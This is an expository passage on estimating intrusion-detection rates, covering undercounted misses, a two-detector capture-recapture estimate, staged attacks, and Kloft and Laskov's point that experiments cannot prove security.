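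Calculating a detection rate requires counting the missed intrusions. Suppose an operator's detector caught 90 intrusions last year and the staff later discovered ten more by other means. The detection rate appears to be 90%. If another 100 intrusions were never discovered, the true rate was 45%, but the records would be the same. Such records tend to overstate the rate because the intrusions that look most normal are the least likely to be found later.

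A second detector can help estimate how many intrusions go undetected. If one detector catches 80 intrusions and another catches 50, including 40 that the first also caught, then the first has caught 80% of the second's cases. If the two fail independently, there were about 100 intrusions. The detectors caught 90 between them, so both missed about 10. But a good disguise may evade both detectors, and then the estimate is too low.

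Operators can stage attacks so that they know the total number, but this again measures detection only of attacks the testers thought of. Kloft and Laskov argue that experiments cannot establish security, because security depends on what an opponent could do and not only on what happens on average. A year with no known intrusions could mean that the detector works, that opponents chose easier targets, or that nobody noticed the intrusions.
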